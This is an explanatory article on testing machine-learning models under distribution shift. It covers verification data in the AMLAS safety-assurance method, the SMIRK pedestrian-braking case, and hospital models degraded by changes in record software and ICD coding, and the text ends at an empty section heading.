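# Testing machine-learning models to breaking point: out-of-distribution test data and records of training data

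## What a stress-test dataset is and how data distributions differ

A stress-test dataset is test data collected to find realistic conditions under which a trained machine-learning model fails. Safety engineers call it verification data. A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past records, such as hospital admissions and their outcomes, and then use to predict the outcomes of new ones. Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of those records and counting the model's errors on it. Verification data differs from the training data in a way the testers can name, such as the date, the hospital or the weather, and the developers do not see it until they consider the model finished.

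### Why a random test misses later failures

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that an infection can set off. They used intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Four hours after a patient's admission, the networks predicted whether sepsis would develop within seven days. The researchers tested them on held-out patients from the same years and then on patients from later years. On the 2017–2019 patients, the networks' AUROC, a ranking score that runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect, was 0.090 below that of networks trained on 2017–2019 records. The practical effect is modest. Of 100 consecutive admissions, about 11 develop sepsis, and the older networks miss roughly one more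 of those 11 than their results on 2008–2010 patients would lead a doctor to expect.

A random test could not have given one. It assigns records to training or testing by lot, so both parts come from the same wards, the same years, the same software and the same diagnostic definitions. Write x for the inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory values), y for the outcome, and P_train(x, y) for the distribution that produced the training records. If f(x) is the model's prediction and L the penalty for an error, the score on a random test set estimates

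R_train = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P_train(x, y) dx dy.

The people who use the model need to know R_test, the same integral taken over P_test(x, y), the distribution at the time and place of use. A larger random test set gives a more precise estimate of R_train but does not change the gap between R_train and R_test.

Records from the same period also resemble one another, which further inflates a model's test score when the data are split at random. *Predicting insect outbreaks using machine learning*, a study of the mountain pine beetle, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases. The classifier's AUROC was 10% higher under a random split, which put cases from the same years in both the training and test sets, than on data held back to represent the future.

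The obvious remedy is a temporal split, with training on earlier records and testing on later ones. This can lower measured performance, but does not always. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease from breath with electronic sensors, found average losses of 0.05 to 0.12 in AUROC. Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, compared random and temporal splits at a children's hospital in Zurich. Logistic regression fell from 0.847 to 0.780 for predicting when doctors would switch a child from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but went from 0.900 to 0.903 for predicting a switch to a narrower antibiotic. They refitted the models for each split, so these figures compare two training sets as well as two test sets. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length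 of Stay* found that in Hong Kong's public hospitals, a mortality model trained on any single year from 2008 to 2017 kept an AUROC above 0.85 on 2018 patients. Splitting by date tests only indirectly for changes in the data, and sometimes nothing that matters to the prediction has changed.

### Development, internal test and verification data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of data by who may use them and when. The team fits and tunes the model on development data, which include what machine-learning papers call the "training set" and the "validation set". The same team keeps internal test data out of the fitting and uses them to see how its candidate models perform on unfamiliar records. Verification data are used only after the team has judged a model fit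 for release.

The held-out 2008–2010 patients in Boston correspond to internal test data. The 2017–2019 patients could have served as verification data, provided the developers knew nothing about them. Hawkins and colleagues insist on that condition because a developer who knows of a failing case can add it to the training set and find a model that gets this case right but still fails on others of the same kind. Testers, unlike developers, look for the breaking point, the level of some measured condition, such as fog density, at which the model stops meeting a stated requirement.

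In machine learning, "validation" usually refers to tuning, but "temporal validation" in a medical paper means testing the model on later patients.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names in circulation for the same problem and proposed one definition. Distribution shift (their term is "dataset shift") occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between training and testing:

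P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y).

The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs. The three usual forms of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The hospital sees different patients, but a patient with given characteristics runs the same risk as before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a shift can do harm even though the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged. With unlimited data, the fitted relation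 would be right everywhere the two populations overlap, but with a finite sample the fit is best where the training patients were most numerous. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men, and because healthy older men were hard to recruit, it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by anything in the blood that varies with age.

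Prior shift is a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed. The standard example is two hospitals where a disease is more common in one than in the other but causes the same symptoms in both. By Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), the probability of disease given particular symptoms then normally changes too. During an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to be caused by the epidemic disease.

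Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome that a new disease rate alone cannot explain. A revised treatment protocol can cause it, because patients with the same measurements now fare differently, and so can a new definition of the outcome. Butler and colleagues note that when doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, the defining signs moved from inflammation to organ dysfunction, so the same patient could count as septic under one definition but not the other. In the formal definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays fixed if the inputs cause the outcome. If the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed.

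Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought these forms of shift occurred together less often than alone, and considered combinations impossible to solve at the time. Butler and colleagues hold that combinations are more common than not in healthcare, and the Boston records favour their view. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found that a change of diagnostic coding system there brought both covariate and concept shift at once, while the share of patients who died stayed level.

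The formulas also don't show why the distributions differ. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that does well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the training patients to match, a sensible response to covariate shift, but this barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would get different readings at each. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. The investigators could not have identified the cause from the two tables of patient data alone, but a record of which devices produced the data would have pointed to it.

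### What the scores measure

A clinical model typically gives each patient a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor wants to know when the model flags someone. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

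A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Statisticians often summarise calibration with an intercept and a slope. The intercept, ideally 0, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average. The slope, ideally 1, falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. A model can rank patients well and still predict their risks poorly. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a model with an AUROC of 0.88 on 152 later patients but a calibration slope of only 0.58, with predicted risks too high on average. Neither the outcome rate nor the predictors had changed by a statistically significant amount. Fitting a model too closely to its development data typically lowers the slope, so the passage of time may not be the cause.

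Some of these measures change even when the model stays the same. One example is a test with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, applied to 1,000 patients before and after the disease becomes twice as common.

| | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 70 | 140 |
| Flagged among them | 56 | 112 |
| Patients without the disease | 930 | 860 |
| Flagged among them | 93 | 86 |
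| All flagged patients | 149 | 198 |
| Positive predictive value | 56/149 ≈ 0.38 | 112/198 ≈ 0.57 |

An alarm is now much more likely to be correct, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a pure prior shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC all condition on whether the patient has the disease, so they don't change, but calibration does. The odds of disease before testing have risen from 0.07/0.93 to 0.14/0.86, a factor of about 2.16, and every patient's true odds have risen by the same factor. If the model was well calibrated before, a patient it still assigns a 20% risk now has a true risk of about 35%.

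AUROC can also change with the test set, because the mix of patients can differ in ways other than prevalence. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, built models of child mortality from four national surveys in Bangladesh. Their neural network reached an AUROC of 0.775 when they pooled the surveys and split them at random, and 0.730 when they trained it on the 2011 and 2014 surveys and tested it on 2022. Most of the gap came from which children were in the test set, rather than from the model going out of date. On the 2,387 births that both test sets contained, the two versions of the network differed by 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.022. A random split within the 2022 survey alone gave an even lower AUROC of 0.669, but that test set held only 71 deaths, so chance could shift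 the score by several hundredths.

Scoring both models on the same records prevents differences between test sets from affecting the comparison. Guo and colleagues compared old and new networks on the same 2017–2019 patients, so the make-up of the test set cannot explain the 0.090 difference between them.

### Hard conditions and foreign ones

A system's operating domain is the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Much of what breaks a model lies inside that range. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car with its high beams on in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Each of these conditions is within the car's operating domain, and so is the combination, but the combination is so rare that data representing normal driving will probably not contain it. They recommend that verification data concentrate on cases like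 this.

If a hospital tries a model on children when its specification restricts it to adults, poor results don't breach any requirement. They are a reason to enforce the restriction, or to train another model before lifting it. When a test set mixes children with difficult adult cases, a single overall score doesn't show whether the model is inadequate for adults or was only used on patients outside its specification.

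Writers often confuse both of these situations with being "out-of-distribution", or OOD. The operating domain is set by a decision about use, whereas OOD status depends on the training data. The icy, foggy road is inside the domain, but it is also OOD if the developers collected data only in dry summers. If they had collected data over several winters, the same scene would be rare but in-distribution. Children remain outside the adult model's domain even if its training set accidentally included some of their records.

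For this reason, whether data is OOD depends on the training data it is compared with. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, calls distributions OOD only with respect to a reference distribution. The Boston patients of 2017–2019 are OOD for the networks trained on data from 2008–2010 and in-distribution for those trained on data from 2017–2019, though their records are identical in both cases. Having the training records is not quite enough to decide what is OOD, because the records are only a sample. Identifying the distribution they came from also requires knowing where, when and how they were collected.

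For models trained on huge collections of text and images, even a list of the training records may be missing. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both, draws its images from COCO, a public photo collection that developers may well have trained on. Before calling these images OOD, *OODBench* estimated their overlap with the training data of open-source models. It concluded with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. It had to extend that result by inference to closed-source models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

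## A road-sign detector tested until it fails

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for arguing that a machine-learning component, such as the road-sign detector in a driverless car, is safe to use. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues published the method as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper by the same six authors, presents the method and works through the design of a stop-sign detector.

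The work has six stages. Engineers first decide what the component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, then turn this into requirements for the model. They then collect data, train the model, verify it and install it. Each stage adds a part to the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails. Verification data are used in the fifth stage, and Hawkins and colleagues want testers to gather data that will push models "to breaking point".

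The method covers models trained in advance on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

### Why developers should not see the failures

Suppose testers photograph 200 stop signs in fog and the detector misses 60 of them. If the developers train on those images, a large neural network can learn to find all 200 signs from incidental details, such as a particular hedge or lamp post, without getting much better at detecting signs in fog. It might still miss nearly 60 of the next 200 signs photographed in fog. The original images give a fair estimate of the miss rate in fog only if nobody has used them to choose or train the model.

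Hawkins and colleagues therefore want testers to withhold from developers both the verification data and information about them. The developers have to know that the detector must work in fog, because both teams work from requirements that mention it, but they shouldn't know which roads, signs or fog densities the testers chose.

How far to separate the two teams depends on how much harm a failure could do. The testers might use data from different hospitals, or the developer might bring in separate engineers or a separate organisation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) follows the same rule, with only the training set available during training and independent testers verifying the model before deployment.

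The team needs some information about the test results to fix the detector. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to analyse the conditions under which a model failed, revise the requirements if necessary and gather more training data. Testers can report that the detector fails in thick fog without handing over the images, but even this reveals something about the test data, so a second round of testing needs new data.

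### From a missed sign to a measurable requirement

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. One that sees a stop sign where there is none may brake suddenly and get hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues start from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign, so one missed frame need not matter. What matters is whether the car recognises the sign with enough road left to stop comfortably. They arrive at three requirements:

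- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign that isn't there is below 1% in each frame.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The detector's output is a set of rectangles drawn on the image, each with a label and a confidence score. To fit this kind of output, Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into one: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A rectangle counts as correct if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. Recall, r, is the detector's sensitivity (the share of real signs it finds), and precision, p, is its positive predictive value (the share of reported signs that are real). Lowering the confidence needed to report a sign raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is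 the area under the curve of precision against recall,

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

Mean average precision is its average over the kinds of object the detector looks for, of which there is only one here.

This single number is a loose substitute for the three original requirements, and 0.90 looks too low. A detector that finds exactly 90% of the signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses 10% of the signs, twice what the first requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues note that developers would have to justify the threshold by showing that a model that meets it also satisfies all three requirements.

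### Rain, fog, glare and damage

The detector must also keep its mean average precision at 0.90 or above as conditions vary. Experts on the operating domain choose the conditions and their limits. Paterson and colleagues suggest six:

| Condition | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
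| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

The testers then add images at the extremes of these ranges. They also add combinations of conditions that have caused problems for human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If they can't photograph such a scene, they create it by altering an existing image.

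The testers test fog separately because it is particularly hard on the car's sensors. They use DeepCert, a tool that works with a mathematical model of fog in which ε measures the fog's strength. For each image in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that no fog weaker than a certain ε will change the detector's classification. Paterson and colleagues illustrate a possible overall result with a hypothetical curve. Mean average precision declines as the fog thickens and drops below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5, which is the breaking point. They say that if the car will not meet fog that thick in normal operation, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough.

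That argument depends on translating 0.5 into something a driver would recognise, such as visibility in metres. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 0.5 means the fog of an ordinary November morning or fog thick enough to close motorways. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, apply the same requirement to tests in general, arguing that for a car, robustness to changes in the weather is more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. Hawkins and colleagues likewise observe that a proof that a network tolerates changes of up to 0.06 in pixel values is little help in predicting how it will cope with rain.

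The fog test's stated goal is for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. The curve alone can't show whether it does, because people would have to be tested on the same foggy images. The test also varies only one condition. A detector that works in fog up to 0.5 at midday might fail at a much lower level at dusk when a branch covers half the sign.

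### What the logs contain

Three of the logs that AMLAS requires, those on data, model development and verification, can help to explain why a model fails, for example if the stop-sign detector does badly in heavy rain.

In the data generation log, the team records its decisions about collecting, processing and adding to the data, with the reasons for them. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that don't occur on British roads. Too few of the images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. An investigator reading the log would first check whether the synthetic rain looks like real rain.

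The model development log covers the choice of model, its settings, the software used to train it and its decision thresholds. The developers in the example save time by starting from a network already trained to interpret the road for an autonomous truck. This makes it harder to tell which test images are out-of-distribution. An image unlike any of the German ones might closely resemble something in the truck's training data, so the team needs to know the history of those data too.

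The verification log lists each test, the reason for it and the range of conditions it covered. It also describes how the testers kept their data from the developers. If the detector had passed in heavy rain, the log would help show that the detector hadn't been trained on the test images.

### Why the failure rate is not the rate on the road

The two versions of AMLAS set different requirements for verification data. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues held all three data sets to the same requirements, including balance (enough examples of each kind) and completeness (examples of every relevant condition). In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues still require verification data to be accurate and relevant to the operating domain, but say the data need not be balanced or complete. They expect testers to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble.

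This makes sense for finding failures, but the overall failure rate then depends on the testers' choices. If e_c is the failure rate under condition c, v_c the share of verification images with that condition and w_c its share of real driving, then

failure rate in the test = Σ v_c e_c, and failure rate in use = Σ w_c e_c.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of signs in fog and 1% otherwise. If half the verification images are foggy, it misses 10.5% of the signs in the test. If only 1% of signs on the road are in fog, it misses about 1.2% of them in use. Testers who never thought of low sun could instead report a failure rate well below the true one. Reporting the miss rate for each condition separately avoids the problem, since anyone who knows how common the conditions are can work out the rate in use.

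Separate results require enough images of each condition, and the number of combinations grows fast. The table above has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, or 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, and ask the team to identify them and explain why they don't matter.

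Even one image per combination would not be enough. A detector that misses 5% of signs has about a 5% chance of detecting every sign in 59 independent images, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in each of the 1,728 combinations, testers would need at least 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images, and the detector could not miss a single sign. Successive frames of the same sign would not count as independent. Excluding impossible combinations would reduce the total a little, but adding one more condition with four levels would quadruple it.

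### SMIRK, a braking system that passed

The stop-sign detector is hypothetical. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a working system, SMIRK, and released the code, the data and the full safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers newer driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model, still lists SMIRK among the field's worked examples.

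In a simulator, SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't look like the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The operating domain is deliberately limited to clear days, an empty single-lane road and at most one pedestrian.

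The simulator offered eight human figures, and images of the same figure on the same road look much alike. Borg and colleagues therefore split the data by figure, so that the model met new people in each test:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
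| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Each figure moved through the same 616 scenarios. The child and the construction worker belong to the operating domain, but their appearance is known to be out-of-distribution. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests.

| Result | Limit | Internal test data | Verification data |
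|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, first network alone | 7% | 0.28% | 0.18% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, with anomaly detector | 7% | 0.31% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m, first network alone | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| False detections per image within 80 m, with anomaly detector | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.015% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The first network handled the unfamiliar figures well, but its false detections fell below the limit only with the help of the anomaly detector, which also rejected real people. These rejections caused only 20 extra misses within 50 metres on the internal test data, but 2,762 on the verification data, of which 2,546 were images of the construction worker.

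The overall figure of 3.2% understates how serious this is. The three pedestrians used for verification moved through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in about a third of the 92,592 images taken within 50 metres. The extra misses alone come to about 8% of his images, which is more than the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, but the system missed them in only 0.81% of images at that range. SMIRK is required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and it arguably fails to do so for the worker.

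According to the record of the training data, the anomaly detector had learned what a pedestrian looks like from three figures in casual or business clothes. It probably rejected the construction worker because work clothes looked too different. If the developers just added the construction worker to the training data, the system would probably pass the same test but might still reject other people in unfamiliar clothes.

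Another requirement changed between its definition and the test. It first allowed two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive frames, but Borg and colleagues used a limit of 3% in the results. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data had two or more misses, which is within the 3% limit but above the original 1%.

In these results, SMIRK came closest to a breaking point when the child was far away. It missed the child in 0.6% of images taken within 80 metres and in 24% of those taken from farther away, where the child takes up only a few pixels. The requirements only cover distances up to 80 metres, so the higher miss rate beyond that doesn't breach them.

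The team also tested the whole system, including the brakes. Six conditions, such as the pedestrian's appearance, direction and speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The team cut these to 25 scenarios with a standard technique meant to include every pairing of values from any two conditions at least once, on the assumption that most faults need only two conditions to coincide. But six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't include them all, and the published list contains only 21. In the only scenario where a pedestrian comes straight towards the car, the car hit her at almost full speed. In another, it hit a pedestrian at 3 metres per second. Both scenarios counted as passes because SMIRK only had to start braking to pass, which it did at the first opportunity.

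A simulator also limits what a test can find. Only objects placed by a script appear on these roads, so the tests for false alarms covered a few geometric shapes but no dogs, bins or road signs.

### Two medical manufacturers try the method

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether AMLAS would suit healthcare. They held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes a system that helps radiologists decide which women to recall after a mammogram. The other identifies patients at high risk of unplanned hospital care, so that the company's staff can coach them. Because the review covers only two companies, it can show what kinds of difficulty arise but not how common they are. Its authors include Ibrahim Habli, who helped to write AMLAS, and employees of two medical technology companies.

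Both manufacturers agreed in principle that developers shouldn't see the verification data, but neither described the three-way split that AMLAS requires. One divided its data into a development set and a trial set, and the other trained on 75% of its data and kept 25% for validation and reporting. The second company warned that separate verification data might be hard to obtain. A car maker can send out a camera on a foggy day, but a medical company relies on its partner hospitals' records, which leave out people who never came for treatment.

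The mammography company runs its model on data from each new hospital and recalibrates it if the results are poor. This is a good way to discover that a hospital differs from the earlier ones. But data used for recalibration can no longer serve as an independent test of the adjusted model.

Neither company used a model development log as part of its safety work. They felt that software should do most of the logging, and one pointed out that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job. It suggested that engineers mark the steps that most affect performance and log every change to those. Software can easily save settings, dates and file versions, but under AMLAS the log should also include the reasons for decisions, which software can't supply, such as why a team thought German images were good enough for British roads.

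In the workshops, Laher and colleagues also discussed drift, a gradual change in the data after training. They reached no agreement on whether it belongs under relevance, completeness, accuracy or balance, the four headings AMLAS uses for data requirements. Relevance seems the closest, since it concerns how well the data match the setting in which the model will work. But a data set can be relevant when the team checks it and stop being relevant after the hospital changes its software. Paterson and colleagues deal with such changes at deployment, when the team records the inputs it expects the model to receive and then monitors whether the real inputs still match.

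## Hospital records before and after a change of software or coding

In 2008 the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed their record-keeping software from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. Nurses kept taking the same measurements, but the database stored them under new codes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured how much worse the change made models that predict which patients will die.

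### Dates that researchers cannot see

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 58,900 admissions to the hospital between 2001 and 2012. To protect patients' privacy, its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The order and spacing of events within one patient's record are still correct, but the dates no longer show which of two patients came first. Most researchers therefore divided the patients into training and test sets at random. Researchers can tell from the codes which software produced a record, but they need the true dates to split the records more finely by time.

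Nestor and colleagues signed a special agreement that gave them the year in which each patient was treated. They used the first intensive-care stay of each patient over 15 who stayed at least 36 hours, 21,877 stays in total. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would last more than three days (47.1% did).

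The inputs were seven demographic values and hourly averages of 181 vital signs and laboratory results. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff don't measure everything every hour. The researchers filled each gap with the last known value and added inputs for whether staff had taken the measurement in that hour and how long ago they had last taken it.

They prepared these data in four ways:

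- The raw version has a separate column for each of the 181 database codes.
- Principal component analysis compresses the raw columns into 68 combinations that capture most of the variation between patients.
- An automatic grouping reads each code's text label and matches it to concepts in a standard medical vocabulary.
- A clinical grouping, which experts made by hand, sorts the 181 codes into 68 quantities, converts them to common units and averages them.

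Nestor and colleagues tried logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) and an LSTM (a neural network for time series) on each version. They also tried GRU-D, a network designed for data with gaps, on every version except the compressed one, which has no gaps.

As a baseline, they ignored the year and split the patients at random, as earlier researchers had. They then simulated a hospital that installs a model and never updates it, by training models on records from 2001–2002 alone and testing them on every later year. To simulate a hospital that retrains annually, they trained a new model for each test year, either on the previous year alone or on all earlier years.

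### Heart rate under a new code

CareVue stored heart rate under code 211, and MetaVision stored it under 220045. The raw version treats these as unrelated columns. Before the change to MetaVision, column 220045 was empty for every patient, so a model could not learn what its values meant. Afterwards column 211 was empty, so every patient appeared to have no heart rate measurement. The same thing happened to the other measurements.

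The table covers models that the researchers retrained each year on all earlier records. It gives the largest fall in AUROC between 2003, the first test year, and any later year.

| Model | Death, raw codes | Death, clinical grouping | Long stay, raw codes | Long stay, clinical grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | no fall |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
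| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | no fall |

Retraining every year did not prevent the fall of 0.29. When the hospital switched, none of the earlier records used the new codes, and most of the training data was still in the old format for some time afterwards. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records, but the other models did not recover quickly.

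The random split hid most of this problem because it put patients from both systems in the training set, so a random forest could learn both heart-rate columns. On raw codes, the model reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the random split. When Nestor and colleagues tested it on each future year in turn, its AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year. With the clinical grouping, the AUROC was 0.86 on the random split and 0.85 on future years.

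With the list of codes, an engineer can see that 211 stops when 220045 starts and that both mean heart rate. The engineer can then merge the two columns, which requires no new patients. Reweighting the old patients could not have worked, because no old record had a value in the new columns. A hospital that knew only that its model's AUROC had fallen by 0.29 might blame sicker patients, new treatments or a badly fitted model, and might spend years collecting new data.

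Besides translating codes, however, the clinical grouping merged measurements that had always been separate, such as glucose from a finger prick and glucose from a blood sample, and this left fewer gaps. Even under the random split, where the software change should matter much less, it raised logistic regression's score for predicting death from 0.71 to 0.85. The higher average scores are therefore weak evidence that the new codes had caused the trouble. The much smaller falls after 2003 are better evidence. None of the four versions translated the codes without merging any measurements, which would have isolated the effect of translation.

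The automatic methods were less successful than the clinical grouping, which worked best. Principal component analysis builds its combinations from columns that vary, so it gets nothing from a column that is always empty in the training data. Matching the text labels helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM. However, experts had to make the clinical grouping by hand for this one database, and another hospital would need its own.

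### A sepsis model that lost its diagnoses

In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues worked with the news site STAT to look for similar failures in models that warn of sepsis. They used MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, whose records then ran from 2008 to 2019. Epic and Dascena sell sepsis models but keep them private, so the researchers built their own from the inputs the companies had published. Their results therefore don't measure how the commercial models perform.

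Dascena's inputs are age and six vital signs. Epic's set has more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders and diagnoses of chronic illness. Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the data hour by hour, and a logistic regression on each set of inputs. The models predicted sepsis six hours ahead from up to 24 hours of data. The training data came from patients in 2008–2010, and the test data came from held-out patients in those years and all patients in later years.

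In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), which gave every diagnosis a new code. To see whether the change mattered, the researchers removed nine diagnoses, including diabetes and heart failure, from Epic's inputs and trained again. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three runs.

| Inputs and model | Random split, all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
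|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, recurrent network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic without diagnoses, recurrent network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic without diagnoses, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena, recurrent network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
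| Dascena, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

By 2017–2019, the recurrent network with Epic's inputs was barely better than chance. Its training records used only ICD-9 diagnosis codes, so it could not identify a diabetic patient whose record used ICD-10. Removing the diagnoses from its inputs reduced the drop in its score from 0.204 to 0.045, and barely changed its score under the random split, which went from 0.787 to 0.783.

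Yang and colleagues concluded that the new codes were a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic's inputs. Their table supports this for the recurrent network but not for logistic regression, which fell by 0.080 with the diagnoses and by 0.082 without them. Something else must have made the logistic regression worse. It probably also affected the version with Dascena's inputs, which used no diagnoses but still fell by 0.047.

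One possible explanation is a change in how the hospital tested for infection. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis when organ function worsens around the time that doctors suspect an infection. Databases don't record suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from antibiotic orders together with samples sent to the microbiology laboratory. In later years staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Screening tests for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell from 39,086 in 2008–2010 to 5,657 in 2017–2019, though these are raw counts rather than rates per patient. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent mergers and partnerships might have changed which patients it treated, and therefore how it tested them.

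A later recorded onset also changes the inputs. The models used data up to six hours before onset and filled any missing earlier hours with zeros, so a patient with the average onset went from about 3 hours of real data to about 6. Patients without sepsis received a random "onset" time, so the number of zeros may have helped the models recognise sepsis, and that clue would have changed when testing habits did. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the models with a corrected onset time, so the effect of the new testing habits is a plausible explanation that they did not test directly.

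### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

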